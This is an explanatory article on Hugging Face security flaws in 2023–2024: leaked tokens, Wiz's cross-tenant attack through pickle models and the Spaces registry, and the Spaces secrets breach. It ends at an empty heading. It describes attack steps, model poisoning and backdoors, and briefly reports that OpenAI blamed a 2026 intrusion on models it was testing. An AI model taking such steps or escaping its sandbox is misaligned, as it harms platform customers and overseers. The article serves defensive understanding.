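# Security flaws found in Hugging Face's platform, 2023–2024

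## What does Hugging Face run, and what has to be protected?

The company Hugging Face hosts machine-learning models, the datasets used to train them, and small applications that demonstrate them. It also runs many of those models and applications on its own servers, so people can try them without installing anything. Between December 2023 and the end of May 2024, three security problems on its platform became public. Users had left working credentials in public files, researchers had broken through the separation between customers, and someone had gained access to credentials that users had stored with their applications.

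### The Hub

The company calls its store the Hub. Each model, dataset or application on the Hub is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history that works with Git, the tool most programmers use for source code. A repository can be public or private. An application that a user builds and Hugging Face hosts is called a Space.

When the first of the three problems came out, in December 2023, the Hub held more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets, according to *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* by Bar Lanyado (2023), a researcher at Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The model figure is about right, since Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, pulled the records of all the model repositories they could list on 18 March 2024 and got 555,755. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*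 now gives over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. These counts exclude the private models and datasets that companies also keep on the Hub. SC Media, citing Forbes, reported that 50,000 organizations, including Microsoft and Google, were using the Hub in spring 2024.

Private models mainly need protection from being copied, while public models need protection from changes by anyone except their owners. Many people who use a public model never look at its page, because they name the repository in a line of Python and a library downloads the files. Anyone who can write to a popular repository can therefore change what thousands of people receive the next time they download it, and most of them would have no reason to check. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches its victims through software, models or data they trust and download.

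### Access tokens

People log in to Hugging Face with a password, but a program, such as a script that fetches a private model every night, uses an access token. The token is a string beginning with "hf_" that lets the program act as a given user. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, it replaces the password when someone works with a repository through Git, is sent with requests to run a model, and is passed as a parameter to the company's Python libraries. Much of the trouble comes from this last use, because programmers sometimes type the token directly into code that later becomes public. Anyone who copies the token can then do whatever the owner's program could do.

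What an access token allows depends on the permission its owner chose. A read token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones. A write token also allows changes to every repository its owner can change, including uploading files, and can create new repositories. Both kinds work beyond the project the owner made them for, while fine-grained tokens are limited to the repositories and actions the owner chooses. By the third case, in May 2024, Hugging Face was calling fine-grained tokens "the new default" in a notice that SecurityWeek quoted.

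It is harder to tell what a token can change when its owner belongs to an organization, which on the Hub is a group account for a company, university or research collective. Each member has a role, such as read, write or admin, and a member's token can do only what both its own permission and the member's role allow in the organization's repositories. A write token from a member with the read role can therefore only read them. But an engineer with the write role at a company with a widely used model might create a write token for a hobby project. If the engineer publishes the hobby code with the token in it, a stranger can use the token to replace the company's model. This can happen without anyone else at the company making a mistake or knowing that the token exists.

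Organizations can narrow this today by sorting their repositories into groups and giving members a separate role in each. One of the roles described in Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* lets people modify only the repositories they created. Organizations that pay for a Team or Enterprise plan can also refuse read and write tokens and accept only fine-grained ones.

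Hugging Face also had an older kind of credential, the organization token, which belonged to an organization rather than a person, so it was hard to tell afterwards who had used it. Hugging Face has since abolished these tokens, but they are part of Lasso Security's findings.

A leaked token keeps working until somebody cancels it. Hugging Face tells users that they can always replace a leaked token, but that anyone who has it can read or write their private repositories in the meantime.

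### Why loading a model can run a program

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, but many model files on the Hub can contain more than numbers. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, has long saved models in pickle, a general-purpose Python format that can hold almost any object a Python program can make.

Pickle manages this by storing instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. Most are harmless, such as "put this piece of text on the stack" (a pile of values waiting to be used), but two can be misused. GLOBAL fetches a function by name from the Python modules on the machine. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. Pickle needs both because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that constructs it. But the format doesn't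 restrict which function a file may name, so an attacker can write a file that fetches `os.system`, the Python function that runs a command on the computer, puts a command on the stack and calls `os.system` with it. Casey and colleagues did this with a harmless command that lists the files in the current folder. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model makes any predictions.

A pickle file can name functions but cannot contain new ones. This limit doesn't help much, because the file can name Python's built-in `exec`, which runs any text as a program, and supply the program as text. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a worked example that does this, printing a taunt and then returning the original data intact. A real attack would omit the taunt, so the victim would see only a model that works as expected.

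Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format as a replacement. A Safetensors file stores only arrays of numbers and descriptions of them. The loader reads the descriptions and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code. Casey and colleagues compared eight formats and marked only Safetensors as safe. However, it stores less than PyTorch's own format, which can also hold a model's architecture and training state. Safetensors users have to get the code that defines the architecture from somewhere else, and that code could be malicious, like any other program.

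Hugging Face considered banning pickle, but wrote in 2024 that it had settled on a middle course "for now" because so many people in the field still used the format. Instead, it scans uploaded files. The scanner reads the list of instructions in a file without carrying them out, shows which functions the file would fetch, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face says this method is not foolproof. When researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz tested the platform, they found that it would run a pickle model even after marking it as dangerous.

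There are also safer ways to load pickle files, but they don't work with every file. PyTorch has a loader that accepts only a model's weights, and *SafePickle* (2026) cites a finding that it rejects 15% of the files on Hugging Face. That is a large share for a platform whose appeal is that everything loads with one line of code. Pickle was still pervasive in September 2025, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), which describes it as a danger both to people who download models and to the companies that host them.

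### Services that run strangers' code

Hosts are at risk because Hugging Face also loads the files it stores. In 2023 and 2024, it did so mainly through three services.

The Inference API let a visitor try a model from its page on the Hub. The visitor typed a sentence into a box, Hugging Face loaded the model on one of its machines, and the answer appeared. In July 2024 Hugging Face offered more than 100,000 models in this way, loaded on demand "on shared infrastructure". Put that together with pickle and the difficulty is plain: any user could upload a model, and loading it meant carrying out whatever instructions the user had put in the file. (The service survives under another name. Hugging Face's *HF Inference* describes it as focused, since July 2025, mostly on smaller models that run on ordinary processors.)

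Inference Endpoints are meant for production use. A business rents dedicated machines to run a model behind its own product, and Hugging Face manages the machines.

Spaces are designed to run users' code, so running it there requires no trick with file formats. The code sits in a repository, and the Space rebuilds and restarts each time its owner uploads a change, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. For the most flexible type of Space, the owner also supplies a Dockerfile, which lists the commands for building the application and the command for starting it. Hugging Face's machines therefore run the owner's commands both during the build and when the application starts, possibly in different environments. Hosted applications like these remain a concern because untrusted parties often develop them and their isolation is weak, according to *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Ying and colleagues,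 2026). Datasets can also carry code, as one did in the break-in that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes.

Many Spaces need their own credentials. For instance, an application that sends questions to another company's language model needs a key to that company's service. Hugging Face lets the owner store the key as a Spaces secret, which is a password, key or token that the Space's code can use but visitors cannot see. Nobody can read a secret back from the settings page after it is saved, and users who copy the Space do not get its secrets.

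Secrets are nevertheless harder to guard than login passwords. A website only has to check a user's password, so it can store a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. But a Spaces application needs the real value of its secrets every time it starts, so Hugging Face has to store them in a recoverable form. Many secrets also give access to accounts at other companies, so a thief could do damage outside Hugging Face.

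### Two customers on one machine

Hugging Face runs many models and Spaces on shared computers, as cloud companies generally do, because giving each one its own would be expensive and most sit idle most of the day. Each program runs in a container, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. The operating system keeps containers apart, but those on the same machine share the operating system's core, so they are less isolated than programs on separate computers. A machine that runs containers is a node, and a group of nodes managed together is a cluster. Hugging Face runs several clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns containers to nodes. The platform stores packaged applications in a container registry and fetches them from there when it needs to start them.

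Each customer in such a system is called a tenant. Tenant isolation keeps one customer's code from reaching another customer's data on shared machines.

Suppose a hospital has a private model that reads X-rays, and a stranger uploads a pickle model containing code that searches for every file it can reach. Kubernetes happens to put both on the same node. If isolation works, the stranger's code finds only the contents of its own container, but if the code can escape, it may find the hospital's model.

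The stranger's code might also reach other customers without touching the other containers on that machine. Each node has credentials for reporting to the software that manages the cluster, and code that obtains them may be able to reach customers on other nodes. If the stranger can overwrite the hospital's packaged application in the registry, the platform will run the altered version the next time it fetches the application. So isolation has to hold on the node, in the management of the cluster and in the registry, because a gap in any of them can defeat the protections in the others.

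### Three kinds of failure

The three cases differ in who made the mistake and who could fix it, so "Hugging Face was hacked" is too broad a label for them.

When a user publishes an access token, the platform can be working as designed and still accept it from whoever uses it. The owner has to cancel the token, although the platform can help by searching for leaked tokens and offering tokens with narrower permissions. If the platform separates its customers badly, however, the hospital in the example could lose its model even if it did everything right. The hospital could have avoided this only by not using the service, and only the platform can fix the flaw.

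An intrusion is an event that may result from a leaked token, a gap in isolation or something else, whereas leaked tokens and weak isolation can exist for years without anyone exploiting them. After an intrusion, someone has to work out what the intruder reached and for how long.

On 4 December 2023, Lasso Security reported that it had found 1,681 valid access tokens in public files on Hugging Face and GitHub. Users had published these credentials themselves, though the platform's old organization tokens also had a flaw. On 4 April 2024, Wiz reported that its researchers had used a malicious model and a malicious Space to get past the separation between customers. In a notice that BTW Media dates to 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and might have obtained some of the secrets stored there.

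## What did Lasso Security find, and who was responsible for the leaked tokens?

In November 2023, Lasso Security's researchers searched for Hugging Face tokens that people had left in public files. They used the ordinary search functions of the Hub and of GitHub, the largest host of source code, to find text formatted like a token. Some matches were invented examples or tokens that their owners had since cancelled. To find the tokens that still worked, the researchers sent each match to "whoami", a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner.

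If the token worked, the reply identified its owner and gave their email address, the token's permission, and the owner's organizations and permissions in each. Lanyado and the other researchers then listed the public and private models and datasets that each owner could reach. They needed no special access, so a thief could have compiled the same list.

### What the tokens could reach

The search found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, VMware and Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's presence on the list suggests that someone with access to its organization had also published a token.

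Lanyado reported that 655 users' tokens had write permission, "77 of them to various organizations". TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* instead described the 655 as tokens belonging to organizations, and Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* described them as accounts whose files an attacker could modify. Neither article mentioned the 77. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* quoted Lanyado's sentence unchanged.

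As Lanyado worded it, only 77 tokens, less than 5% of the total, could change an organization's repositories. The other 578 write tokens would have worked only on individual users' repositories. Lanyado didn't say how many organizations the 77 covered. It could be more or fewer than 77, since one person can belong to several organizations and several people can belong to the same one. A reader of TechTarget's version could instead conclude that outsiders were able to alter models at most of the 723 organizations.

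Even so, some of the 77 tokens gave the researchers read and write access to the organizations behind three widely used families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, Bloom from the research collaboration BigScience Workshop, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Each organization had models with millions of downloads.

The researchers could also edit 14 datasets that people were downloading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. An attacker with that access could add examples that teach a model something false or harmful, which is called training data poisoning. The attack is hard to undo because repairing the dataset doesn't fix models already trained on it.

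The team could also access more than 10,000 private models and over 2,500 datasets. Lanyado wrote that the team was able to "steal" them (quotation marks in the original). The report shows the download of one private model, which belonged to Microsoft.

To demonstrate write access, the researchers created a new model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organization. Lanyado reported no change to any existing model. The test alone doesn't prove that the token allowed such changes. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024) describes a "contributor" role that limits people to repositories they created. If the token's owner had that role, someone using the token could have created "test" but not changed Llama 2. The claim of full control therefore depends on the permissions that whoami returned, which are good evidence because the Hub uses the same permissions to decide whether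 to accept an upload.

The study could not establish whether anyone else had found the tokens first, because a whoami reply shows a token's current permissions but not who has used it.

### From a script to a changed model

A token in a script can become a problem for people who have never seen the script. In a later case, the security company Tenable (2025) found a Hugging Face token in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source project on models that handle images and text. The token had privileged permissions in three organizations on the Hub.

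A stranger who copied such a token would first use whoami to learn which organizations the token let them change, then upload a file with the same name as one of those organizations' model files. The change would look like the owner's work, and anyone who later downloaded the model would receive the new file unless they had specified an older version.

Owners can make such a change stand out by signing their own uploads with a separate cryptographic key. The Hub marks each signed change as "Verified", and a thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. But the mark appears on the website, so someone whose program downloads the model automatically is unlikely to see it.

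Safetensors files limit the damage a thief can do because, unlike pickle files, they can't run the thief's commands. But the format doesn't check whether a model's weights have been altered. A thief could train a copy of a programming model to leave a security hole in certain kinds of code, then upload the result as a valid Safetensors file. Users probably wouldn't notice, because the model would answer most questions as before.

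The thief also controls the rest of the repository and could replace the Safetensors file with a pickle. Users would then be safe only if their software blocked it from loading. Safetensors also doesn't prevent a thief from copying a private model.

The Safetensors format also does not show who produced a file. According to Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, the security company HiddenLayer found that attackers could hijack the Hugging Face service that converts models to Safetensors and alter the models users submitted. A user who converted a model for safety could therefore have received a tampered one.

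Tenable asked the LLaVA-NeXT project for a security contact on 14 April 2025 and again on 2 May. After getting no response, it proposed a change to the project's code in the hope that the maintainers would notice. There was still no official fix when Tenable published its warning, so it advised people to treat everything from the three organizations as untrusted.

### The retired organization tokens

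Most of what Lasso found began with a user's mistake, but the organization tokens also exposed a flaw in the platform. Hugging Face had announced that it was retiring these tokens and had changed the login function in its Python library to check a token's type and reject them.

The library runs on the user's own computer, where the user can edit it. Its check can therefore steer honest users towards newer tokens, but only the server can block someone determined to use an old one. Lanyado and colleagues got past the check by making small changes to the login function, then tried some of the organization tokens they had found. Hugging Face's servers blocked writing with these tokens but still allowed reading, which is how the researchers downloaded the private Microsoft model.

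The organization that leaked the token had still made a mistake, but its staff might have read the announcement and reasonably concluded that old tokens in old code were now harmless. They also could not fix the server themselves. Hugging Face fixed it after Lasso's report, so that organization tokens no longer worked for reading either, and abolished the tokens in 2024.

### Who should have acted?

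Hugging Face said the tokens had leaked "due to users posting their tokens" on the Hub, GitHub and other sites. In its statement to TechTarget, the company advised users not to publish tokens on any site that hosts code. It said it had invalidated all the tokens Lasso detected. It also said it would give companies finer control over token permissions, detect malicious behaviour, and work with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories.

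Lanyado thought the platform should have been doing more already. Hugging Face, the report argued, should constantly scan for published tokens, and either revoke them or warn their owners. GitHub was already revoking its own tokens when someone uploaded them to a public repository. Lasso had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as urgent, but the comparison with GitHub is a fair one. (Techzine wrote that Hugging Face already offered some kind of notification about exposed tokens in 2023, without explaining how it worked.)

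One objection to automatic scanning is that it produces false alarms. An automated Hub account called token-scanner once posted a public warning on a Space that read *You might be exposing a secret token, is this intended?* Someone replied that the alarm was false because the application used an image of the Meta logo, which involved a 40-character string that looked like a key for Cohere, another AI company. If the key had been real, the warning would also have told anyone who read it where to find the key.

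This objection is weak for Hugging Face's own tokens, though. The company issues them, so it can check whether a string is a working token without guessing from its format. It also stores the Hub's public files and can search them more easily than Lasso could. Revoking a token will stop any program that depends on it, but leaving it active once it is public means trusting that nobody else will copy it.

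Hugging Face was right that users caused the leaks, but this explains less well who had to bear the risk. People who downloaded Llama 2 had published nothing, and they could neither see that a token had leaked nor cancel it. Hugging Face decided how much each kind of token could do and could cancel all of them, as it showed after Lasso told it where to look. It had a better excuse for the tokens on GitHub, since it needed another company's help to search there.

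### What changed afterwards

By August 2024 Hugging Face had added TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner for leaked credentials, to the checks it runs on every upload. Leon explains in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* that the scanner goes through each new or changed file. When it finds what looks like a credential, it tries to log in to the service that would have issued it. If the login works, Hugging Face emails the user.

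Testing credentials this way removes false alarms like the one about the logo, but it can also miss real leaks. If the network fails during the test, a working key stays unverified and its owner gets no email. Users can also turn the emails off, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. Even when an email is sent, the key keeps working until someone acts on it.

Lasso had asked for leaked tokens to be revoked, as well as for warnings. In its notice about the 2024 Spaces intrusion, Hugging Face said it had expanded its ability to identify leaked tokens and "proactively invalidate them", SecurityWeek reported. Anyone who finds Hugging Face tokens can now submit them, singly or in batches, to the company, which cancels them at once and emails their owners. Hugging Face gives the same reply whether or not a submitted token exists, so nobody can use the service to test stolen ones. With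 this service, Tenable could have disabled the LLaVA-NeXT token without waiting for the maintainers. GitHub (2026) offers a similar service for its own tokens.

The promised work with GitHub is harder to assess. GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025) lists Hugging Face access tokens among the patterns added to its scanner over the previous few months, about a year after Hugging Face's statement. That helps GitHub detect tokens in repositories, but Hugging Face had spoken of preventing their publication.

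GitHub can do that for some credentials by blocking the upload. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that blocking roughly halves the rate at which the credentials GitHub recognizes reach public code. GitHub also forwards some leaked credentials to the companies that issued them, but the companies don't have to revoke them. Half of the working credentials in the study had been public for more than two years.

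Organizations that pay also gained the finer control that Hugging Face had promised. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes how administrators can see which tokens have access to their organization and require approval for each new one. This solves much of the problem of an engineer's hobby project exposing a company's model, since the company can now know that the token exists. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can also block a member's token from the organization themselves, though it will still work elsewhere.

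Some programs are better off without a long-lived token. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), automated systems can build and publish models without a stored token. The system proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a token that soon expires, so the script contains no credential to steal if a programmer later publishes it.

### The 2026 scan

Truffle Security later ran a much larger search of the Hub, scanning all 187 million files in its public datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). It found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. They included database logins, keys to cloud accounts and tokens for publishing software. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked credentials, but it confirmed that these worked by testing them against the services that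 had issued them.

Hugging Face tokens made up only a small part of the total. Of these, 237 had write access and, according to the scan, 70 had administrator rights in an organization. They are the most awkward for Hugging Face because it had issued them and was hosting the public files that contained them. It had also said two years earlier that it was proactively cancelling leaked tokens, but its system had evidently missed some.

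For the other credentials, Hugging Face's emails may go to the wrong person. A financial-technology company's key for Amazon's cloud service ended up on the Hub because someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a public dataset, and about 18 copies of the key spread from there. Emailing the people who uploaded those copies would not alert the company, and deleting one copy would leave the others. Only the company or Amazon could disable the key. Hugging Face cooperated with the study, and its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, contributed code that lets TruffleHog scan another kind of storage on the Hub.

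Comparing Lasso's counts with Truffle Security's from 2026 doesn't show whether leaks became more or less common. Truffle Security's total of 221,303 is more than a hundred times Lasso's 1,681, but it includes credentials for many services, while Lasso counted only Hugging Face tokens. The 237 write tokens from 2026 are nearly two-thirds fewer than Lasso's 655, but Lasso searched code on GitHub as well as the Hub, while the later scan covered only datasets. Much of the text in those datasets comes from elsewhere, including old code and conversations, so a token found there in 2026 may have leaked years before. Finding out whether Hugging Face's users have become more careful would require repeating Lasso's search of the same two sites and counting the same kind of token.

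## How could a malicious model or application reach other customers?

In the attacks that Wiz reported on 4 April 2024, its researchers uploaded a model and an application as ordinary users, without needing a leaked token or a mistake by another customer. Through the model, they reached the credentials of a node. Through the application, they reached a registry where they could overwrite other customers' programs. Wiz showed Hugging Face the findings before publishing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*.

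### From a model to the cluster

The researchers began with a copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, because its repository already contained the files that specify how Hugging Face should run it. They altered the copy so that loading it would open a connection through which they could type commands. They uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction from the Inference API, which loaded the pickle file and opened the connection.

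They also made a more convenient version. When it received a keyword they had chosen, it ran a command on Hugging Face's machine and returned the result as its answer. It answered normal questions as GPT-2 would, so anyone else trying the model would have seen nothing odd.

Hugging Face could have stopped the attack here by refusing to run pickle models or by loading only their weights, though loading only weights also rejects some harmless models. But a company that runs strangers' models has to expect that some of them will run code. At this point the researchers controlled only their own container.

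The container ran on a cluster that Hugging Face operated in Amazon's cloud. Amazon gives each machine, or node, in the cluster access to a metadata service, an internal address that provides information about the node and temporary credentials that prove its identity. Only the node's own software needed those credentials, but the service also answered requests from inside the container, so the researchers' code was able to obtain them.

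Wiz described this as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default, and had used the same technique as a puzzle in a public hacking contest before it began studying Hugging Face. The defence was also well known. Amazon's newer metadata service lets the owner limit how many network hops a reply can make, and a container is usually one hop further away than the node it runs on. A limit of one therefore lets the node get its credentials without letting the container get them. Wiz recommended this setting, which would have stopped the attack at its second step.

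The researchers next exchanged the node's Amazon identity for a token that the cluster's management software would accept. This required the cluster's name, which they tried and failed to guess. But the node had permission, by default, to look up the machines in Hugging Face's account, and a label on those machines contained the name. Removing that permission would have slowed the researchers down, but keeping the name secret is weak protection because it may appear in logs or documentation.

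With the new token, they listed all the programs running in the cluster. They also looked up their own container's entry and read the associated secrets, which are the passwords and keys the cluster supplies to a program. Wiz said these secrets made it possible to move further through the cluster.

This last step is harder to block with a single setting, because a node has to fetch the secrets of the programs it starts. The platform can instead limit what an attacker can do with a stolen node identity by putting different customers' models on different nodes and giving each container credentials that work only for its customer's data. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, recommended this kind of separation to other companies that run users' models, in CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*.

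### How far did the researchers get?

According to Wiz's detailed account, its researchers' code stayed in its container and obtained the node's credentials over the network. In the report's introduction, Wiz wrote that the researchers had used "container escape techniques" to break out of their part of the service, but that term usually means breaking through the operating system's barrier around a container so that the attacker's code runs directly on the node.

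Hugging Face needed to block containers from accessing the metadata service and reduce the permissions of a node's identity. Patching the operating system or container software, which is generally necessary after a true container escape, would not have helped because the barrier around the container had not broken.

Wiz's accounts also differ on whether the researchers reached other customers' data. The detailed report describes the steps up to reading the secrets, then discusses what could have happened next. Wiz wrote that the secrets "could have had a significant impact on the platform" in an attacker's hands, and that secrets in shared systems often lead to other customers' data. The report contains no example of another customer's model.

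Wiz claimed more in a separate summary of the case, writing that its researchers did gain access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. The Information reported, from interviews with Tamari and Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, that they had been able to access and edit customers' private models. For a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Wiz advertised access to private models, datasets "and even user prompts", though that list covered several companies' platforms. One of the speakers, Hillai Ben-Sasson, put the total at "millions of confidential AI artifacts" in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). That figure covers Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP together, and the article doesn't break it down by provider.

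The larger claims are plausible, given that the researchers held a node's identity and could read secrets. The report documents the earlier steps in enough detail for another specialist to judge them, but the larger claims rest on Wiz's word. Reports of this kind normally leave out evidence that would expose customers. Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" in its response but did not say whether the researchers had opened anyone's files. The safest reading is that Wiz demonstrated a way to reach other customers' data and says that it reached that data.

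### From an application to the registry

The second finding concerned Spaces. The researchers wrote a Dockerfile for their own Space and first put their code in the command that starts the application. After exploring the running Space, they found it "quite restrictive and isolated".

The researchers then moved their code to the build commands, which Hugging Face runs earlier and in a different environment. This environment was connected to an internal container registry so that it could store the finished application. The registry also held other customers' applications, and it didn't restrict each build to its own. From inside their build, the researchers could download or replace any packaged application in the registry.

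If a company ran a Space that translated contracts, an attacker could have downloaded the packaged application, added code that copied each contract to an outside server, and uploaded the altered version under the same name. Visitors would have reached the attacker's version at the usual address. The company's repository would have looked unchanged because the attacker had altered only the package built from it. The new code would also have received any secrets the company had stored for the Space.

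Wiz wrote that write access "could have" led to attacks on customers' Spaces, and its separate summary called such an attack theoretical. It did not report replacing anyone's application. The caution is understandable, since proving the attack on a real customer would have meant tampering with that customer's program. The important part of the finding is the permission to overwrite, which Wiz stated without qualification.

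To prevent this, Wiz recommended limiting access to registries and requiring a login even for those that only internal machines can reach. A login shared by every build would not have been enough, because each build also needed a credential that let it write only to its own application. Hugging Face seems to have mistakenly treated the build machines as part of its trusted internal network, although they ran commands that strangers had written.

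### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face published its own post alongside Wiz's report. The company said it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit" but gave few details of the repairs. The most specific was that it had needed to "significantly segment" the areas where it uses models. It presented the findings as a problem with pickle and did not mention the registry, which the researchers had reached without pickle.

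Hugging Face also announced that it had started using two of Wiz's products, one that looks for known vulnerabilities and one that checks whether a company has configured its cloud services safely. It had built its own tools on top of them to repair some problems automatically, especially in Spaces. The configuration product was relevant because both findings came from settings that gave a customer's code too much access.

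This made Wiz a supplier to the company whose flaws it had just described. Wiz's report mentioned the adoption and, a few lines later, invited readers to request a demonstration. Hugging Face admitted the flaws and Wiz explained how they worked, so the commercial tie is no reason to doubt that they existed. It does make Wiz a less reliable source on the repairs. Ben-Sasson later praised Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP for handling the reports professionally, and TechTarget wrote that the providers had addressed the weaknesses, but a supplier has little to gain from saying that a customer's repairs fell short.

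Hugging Face declared the issues resolved before it had the results of its annual penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission. According to Wiz, the test was still under way and was meant to confirm that the repairs were sufficient.

### Similar weaknesses elsewhere on the platform

On 21 February 2024, six weeks before Wiz's report, HiddenLayer described a similar flaw in the service that converts pickle models to Safetensors. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the service loaded each submitted model in the same container that held the access token of an official bot, which proposed the converted files to the models' owners. HiddenLayer's researchers got the live service to run code from their model and contact a server outside Hugging Face, so the code could also have sent out the token, though they did not take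 it. An attacker with the token could have proposed malicious changes to any repository under the bot's name. Owners would probably have accepted many of them, since the bot had already made 42,657 contributions and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some. In their own Space, the researchers also showed that altered code could remain active after a visitor reloaded the page. On the real service, an attacker could have used this to tamper with every model submitted afterwards. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, contacted Hugging Face before publishing and reported no sign of tampering in the popular Google model it used as an example.

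According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that code run in its dataset-processing system had led to node-level access and stolen credentials, and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to models it was testing. The intrusion shows a similar weakness in another part of the platform, but it does not show that the 2024 repairs failed.

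### Should Hugging Face have run pickle files at all?

The Inference API ran pickle models even when Hugging Face's own scanner had marked them as dangerous. In its reply to Wiz, Hugging Face considered banning pickle files or doing nothing about them, but chose to allow them while reducing the risk.

Hugging Face argued that much of the use of pickle was low-risk or for testing, and that people doing such work preferred a format they knew. It said that continuing to allow pickle was a burden on its engineers, who had to write warnings, build scanners and promote Safetensors instead. It ended its post with a warning that pickle "may be unsupported in the near future".

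All three options concern which files Hugging Face accepts, but the company does not have to run every file it stores. It could have let people download a flagged model from the Hub at their own risk but refused to load it on machines shared with other customers. If the flagged model was harmless, its owner would have lost an online demonstration, a much smaller loss than a ban.

The number of harmless models that would have been blocked depends on how often the scanner is wrong. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless pickle files from popular repositories, and it flagged 177 of them. That overstates the scanner's error rate on the Hub as a whole, because the sample consisted of files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, plus 21 that it had wrongly marked "unsafe". Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, only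 those 21 were labelled "unsafe", while 2,998 had the milder label "caution", so refusing to run only the "unsafe" files would have affected very few popular models.

The scanner can also miss malicious files. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had missed, probably because their makers had compressed them in an unusual format, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. The scanner also had trouble with broken pickle files because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python runs a file's instructions one by one, so it may run the harmful part before it reaches the damage. Hugging Face removed the models soon after ReversingLabs reported them.

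Refusing to run flagged files would have stopped careless attackers, but some skilled ones would still have got through. Hugging Face therefore needed strong isolation either way, and its isolation failed in 2024. Even so, running files that its own scanner had flagged as dangerous added risk for little benefit.

Hugging Face also complained that open-source projects and large technology and security companies had been "largely silent", leaving it to develop and pay for the defences. This was somewhat unfair to the partners it named in the same post. Microsoft had worked with it on PickleScan, and EleutherAI and Stability AI had joined it in arranging a security audit of Safetensors. But the complaint was fair to make about PyTorch, because its loading function still ran any code in a pickle file by default, and Hugging Face could not change that default itself.

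Within a year, PyTorch changed the function to load only weights unless the user turns the restriction off, starting with version 2.6 (PyTorch, *BC-Breaking Change*). Some libraries turn it off so that their models keep working. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flair, a text-analysis library with one model that has been downloaded more than a million times. People who load that model must again rely on scanners, and Hugging Face's scanner flags it as suspicious although it is harmless.

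Hugging Face's own policy has changed less. According to its documentation, the Hub still accepts pickle files, then scans and labels them. The documentation also advises users not to load files from people they don't trust. When a scan finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner to remove the file. The Hub now also shows scan results from two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI. JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by examining what the code in a file does. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that such code is not always malicious. The pickle documentation does not cover whether Hugging Face's servers will still run a model with an "unsafe" label.

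Hugging Face has put more effort into making pickle unnecessary. In April 2026 it handed Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which also oversees PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the danger of pickle was acceptable when the field was young, but not once sharing models had become central to it.

Pickle seems to be less common in newer models. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025, and 21% offered their models only in that format. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes repositories of any age, and owners often leave old pickle files online after adding a Safetensors version.

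A complete ban on pickle would still be disruptive, because repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month in the 2025 study. A ban on new pickle uploads would affect far fewer people than it would have in 2024, though some of them work at large companies. NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI all have newer repositories with pickle files, and OpenAI's most popular pickle model has 7.2 million downloads a month.

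## What is known about the 2024 breach of Spaces secrets?

In the last week of May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to Spaces, the part of its platform that runs users' applications. It disclosed the intrusion on 31 May, and the technology press covered it in early June. Lasso and Wiz had each explained step by step what they did, but the public account of this intrusion comes from Hugging Face's own notice, which contains no explanation of how the intruder got in.

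### What Hugging Face claimed

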